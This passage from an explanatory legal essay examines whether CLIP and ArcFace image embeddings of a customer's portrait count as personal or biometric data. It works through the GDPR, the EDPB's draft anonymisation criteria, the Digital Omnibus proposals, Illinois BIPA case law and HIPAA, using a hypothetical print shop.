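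In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether identifiability depends on who holds the data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to tell who had written them. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

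The Court held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the sender but anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the Court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR.

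If the print shop plans to give its vectors to a university lab, it should therefore tell Ana when she uploads her portrait, even if the lab could never identify her. Whether the vectors are anonymous for the lab is harder to say. Deloitte lacked the information that linked comments to their authors, and the SRB could withhold it. The shop can withhold its customer list, but the lab can still download the encoder, run it on photos from the web, and compare the results with Ana's vector.

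| Who holds the vectors | Whose means of identification count | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Print shop, with account numbers | The shop's | Personal data |
| Print shop, without account numbers | The shop's, and those of anyone likely to obtain the vectors | Probably personal data, because the shop keeps receiving photos of the same customers |
| Cloud company storing them for the shop | The shop's | Same as for the shop |
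| Independent lab | The lab's, and those of anyone it is likely to pass them to | Depends mainly on access to photos of the customers |

The cloud company can't claim the vectors are anonymous just because it never receives a photo. It acts on the shop's behalf, and the EDPB wants to stop companies from escaping the law by outsourcing. The lab makes its own decisions, so its own means of identifying Ana count. But if the lab is likely to pass the vectors to someone who may be able to identify her, the EDPB would treat them as personal data for the lab too.

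### The EDPB's three criteria

The EDPB offers three criteria for testing whether a dataset is anonymous. A dataset that meets all three can safely be considered anonymous, but one that fails any of them needs further analysis.

*No record isolation* means that the data contain no unique combination of values belonging to one person. A vector of 512 decimal numbers will almost always be unique, so the shop's collection fails this test. Uniqueness alone doesn't identify Ana, since two photos of her also have different vectors. The shop would next have to check whether someone could use the unique record to single her out.

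*The EDPB's anonymisation standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, defines *no linkage* as meaning that no record can be linked with certainty or high likelihood to a record about the same person in another dataset. A copy of Ana's portrait on social media would probably be enough to fail this criterion. Bajar and colleagues cite the same criterion in their brain-scan study and conclude that releasing vectors instead of scans does not by itself establish anonymity.

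*No inference* means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge about the population. The EDPB suggests checking this dependence by removing the person's record and trying the inference again.

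Suppose the shop learns from its vectors that people with beach photos tend to buy blue frames, and applies this pattern to a new customer. The shop would find much the same pattern without any one person's vector, so this doesn't violate the criterion. Finding Ana's vector, however, reveals that someone uploaded her portrait to this shop, which nobody could learn from the collection without her record. If her vector came from a different photo than the one the attacker already had, the method of Chen and colleagues might also reveal what else that photo shows.

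A company can apply the criteria regardless of who holds the data, which is simpler but may lead it to treat anonymous data as personal. The shop's vectors would fail this test, so the shop could then consider each holder separately. If its security is good, it can often discount access by outsiders. But in one of the EDPB's examples, a media company has to take hackers into account because its security is outdated and it has had break-ins before.

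The result can also change over time, so the EDPB recommends repeating the assessment as technology improves and more outside information becomes available. Even if the stored vectors stay the same, attackers may train better probes or find more photos of Ana.

The EDPB adopted these guidelines as a consultation draft on 7 July 2026, so the criteria may still change. Comments were due by 30 October, according to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026).

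### Proposals to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, adding to Article 4(1) that information is not personal data for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, even if a possible later recipient could. Under that change, the EDPB's rule about passing data on would no longer have made the vectors personal data for the lab.

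The member states rejected the addition. The position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and introduces standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. New wording would also clarify when someone is identifiable, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

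Changing the definition of personal data may differ little in practice from clarifying it. According to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026), a September draft left the definition unchanged but stated that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The Court of Justice had already held something close to this.

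Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading that work, also opposes amending the definition, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). For now, the existing Article 4(1) applies to Ana's vector.

### When features become biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly, as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. An ArcFace vector easily fits this definition. A CLIP vector is a borderline case, because the encoder processes the whole picture and, at a strict threshold, matches less than a third of same-person pairs. The definition doesn't set a minimum accuracy for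 the identification.

Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This rule doesn't apply while the print shop uses the vectors only to suggest frames, even if they could identify Ana. It probably does apply if the shop's fraud team starts searching the same stored vectors for other photos of the same person. A search for copies of the same picture is harder to classify, because it can find a reused portrait without recognising the person.

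Article 9 also covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Simple classifiers can predict this from CLIP vectors, and an ordinary portrait often reveals it too. It is less clear how far this part of Article 9 applies to a company that never tries to infer ethnicity.

Even if Article 9 doesn't apply, the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) restricts how the shop can use the vectors. The shop must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the purposes, the context, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Ana uploaded her portrait to have it printed. Suggesting a frame is closely related to that purpose, but comparing her face with those of suspected fraudsters is not, and she could lose her account because of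 a false match. Deleting the photo is a safeguard, but it doesn't make fraud screening more closely related to printing.

Removing account numbers can make it harder for Ana to have her vector deleted. Under Article 11, a company that can't identify someone in its data generally doesn't have to answer such requests unless the person provides enough information to do so. Ana could send her original portrait, and the shop could run it through CLIP to find her vector.

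### The Illinois list

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 instead lists the identifiers it protects: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects biometric information, which is any information based on one of these identifiers and used to identify an individual, however a company converts or stores it. A private company needs a written release before collecting either. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

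If the print shop operated in Illinois, the main question would be whether running CLIP on Ana's portrait counts as scanning the geometry of her face. The shop could point out that the statute excludes photographs and doesn't treat anything derived from them as biometric information. But in *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal trial court allowed a claim over face templates made from photos to proceed. Those templates came from software built to recognise faces, so the decision doesn't settle how the law treats a general-purpose encoder such as CLIP.

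A vector's legal status may also depend on whether it can identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a biometric identifier must be able to do so. Facebook had computed numerical "face signatures" for people in uploaded photos, including people who didn't use Facebook. The court found that the statute didn't cover these signatures because they couldn't identify anyone. On that reading, a company might have to defend its claim about CLIP vectors against experiments showing that they can match faces.

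The Illinois statute's list of identifiers leaves gaps that the GDPR does not. A vector from a brain scan isn't based on any of the listed identifiers, however well it links a patient's records. American hospitals must instead follow the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that a hospital can treat data as de-identified if it removes 18 categories of identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone. They argue that evidence of linkage could call that status into question when a model leaks patient data, although the law is uncertain. The same argument might apply to a hospital that measures linkage in its vectors before releasing them. HIPAA also has a more flexible alternative, in which an expert documents that the risk of identification is very small.

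### Regulating what a model learns or how people use it

Song and Shmatikov argue that overlearning challenges laws such as the GDPR. They reason that if networks inevitably learn attributes beyond their task, nobody can list everything a model has learned, let alone control it. They conclude that rules that depend on such a list can't work, and they want regulators to focus on how people use models.

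The point about listing is convincing, since the features that Stadler and colleagues censored always leaked some other attribute. But the shop can apply Article 4(1) to Ana's vector without a full list of what the encoder has learned. It only has to find out whether someone could realistically pick her out, and it can test that with a search. A failed search wouldn't prove that nobody could, since a better probe might succeed. The EDPB therefore recommends safety margins and expects companies to document their tests.

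The biometric rule in Article 9 already regulates use in roughly the way Song and Shmatikov suggest. It applies to the fraud team's search but not to the frame suggestions, and applying it doesn't require knowing what else CLIP has learned. But customers and regulators can't easily see which searches a company runs on its own vectors.

A rule about use also does little to deter a thief. The definition of personal data helps because it depends on what people could do with the vectors, including people the shop never meant to give them to. If the vectors became personal data only when someone used them to identify Ana, the GDPR wouldn't require the shop to secure them until she had already been identified.
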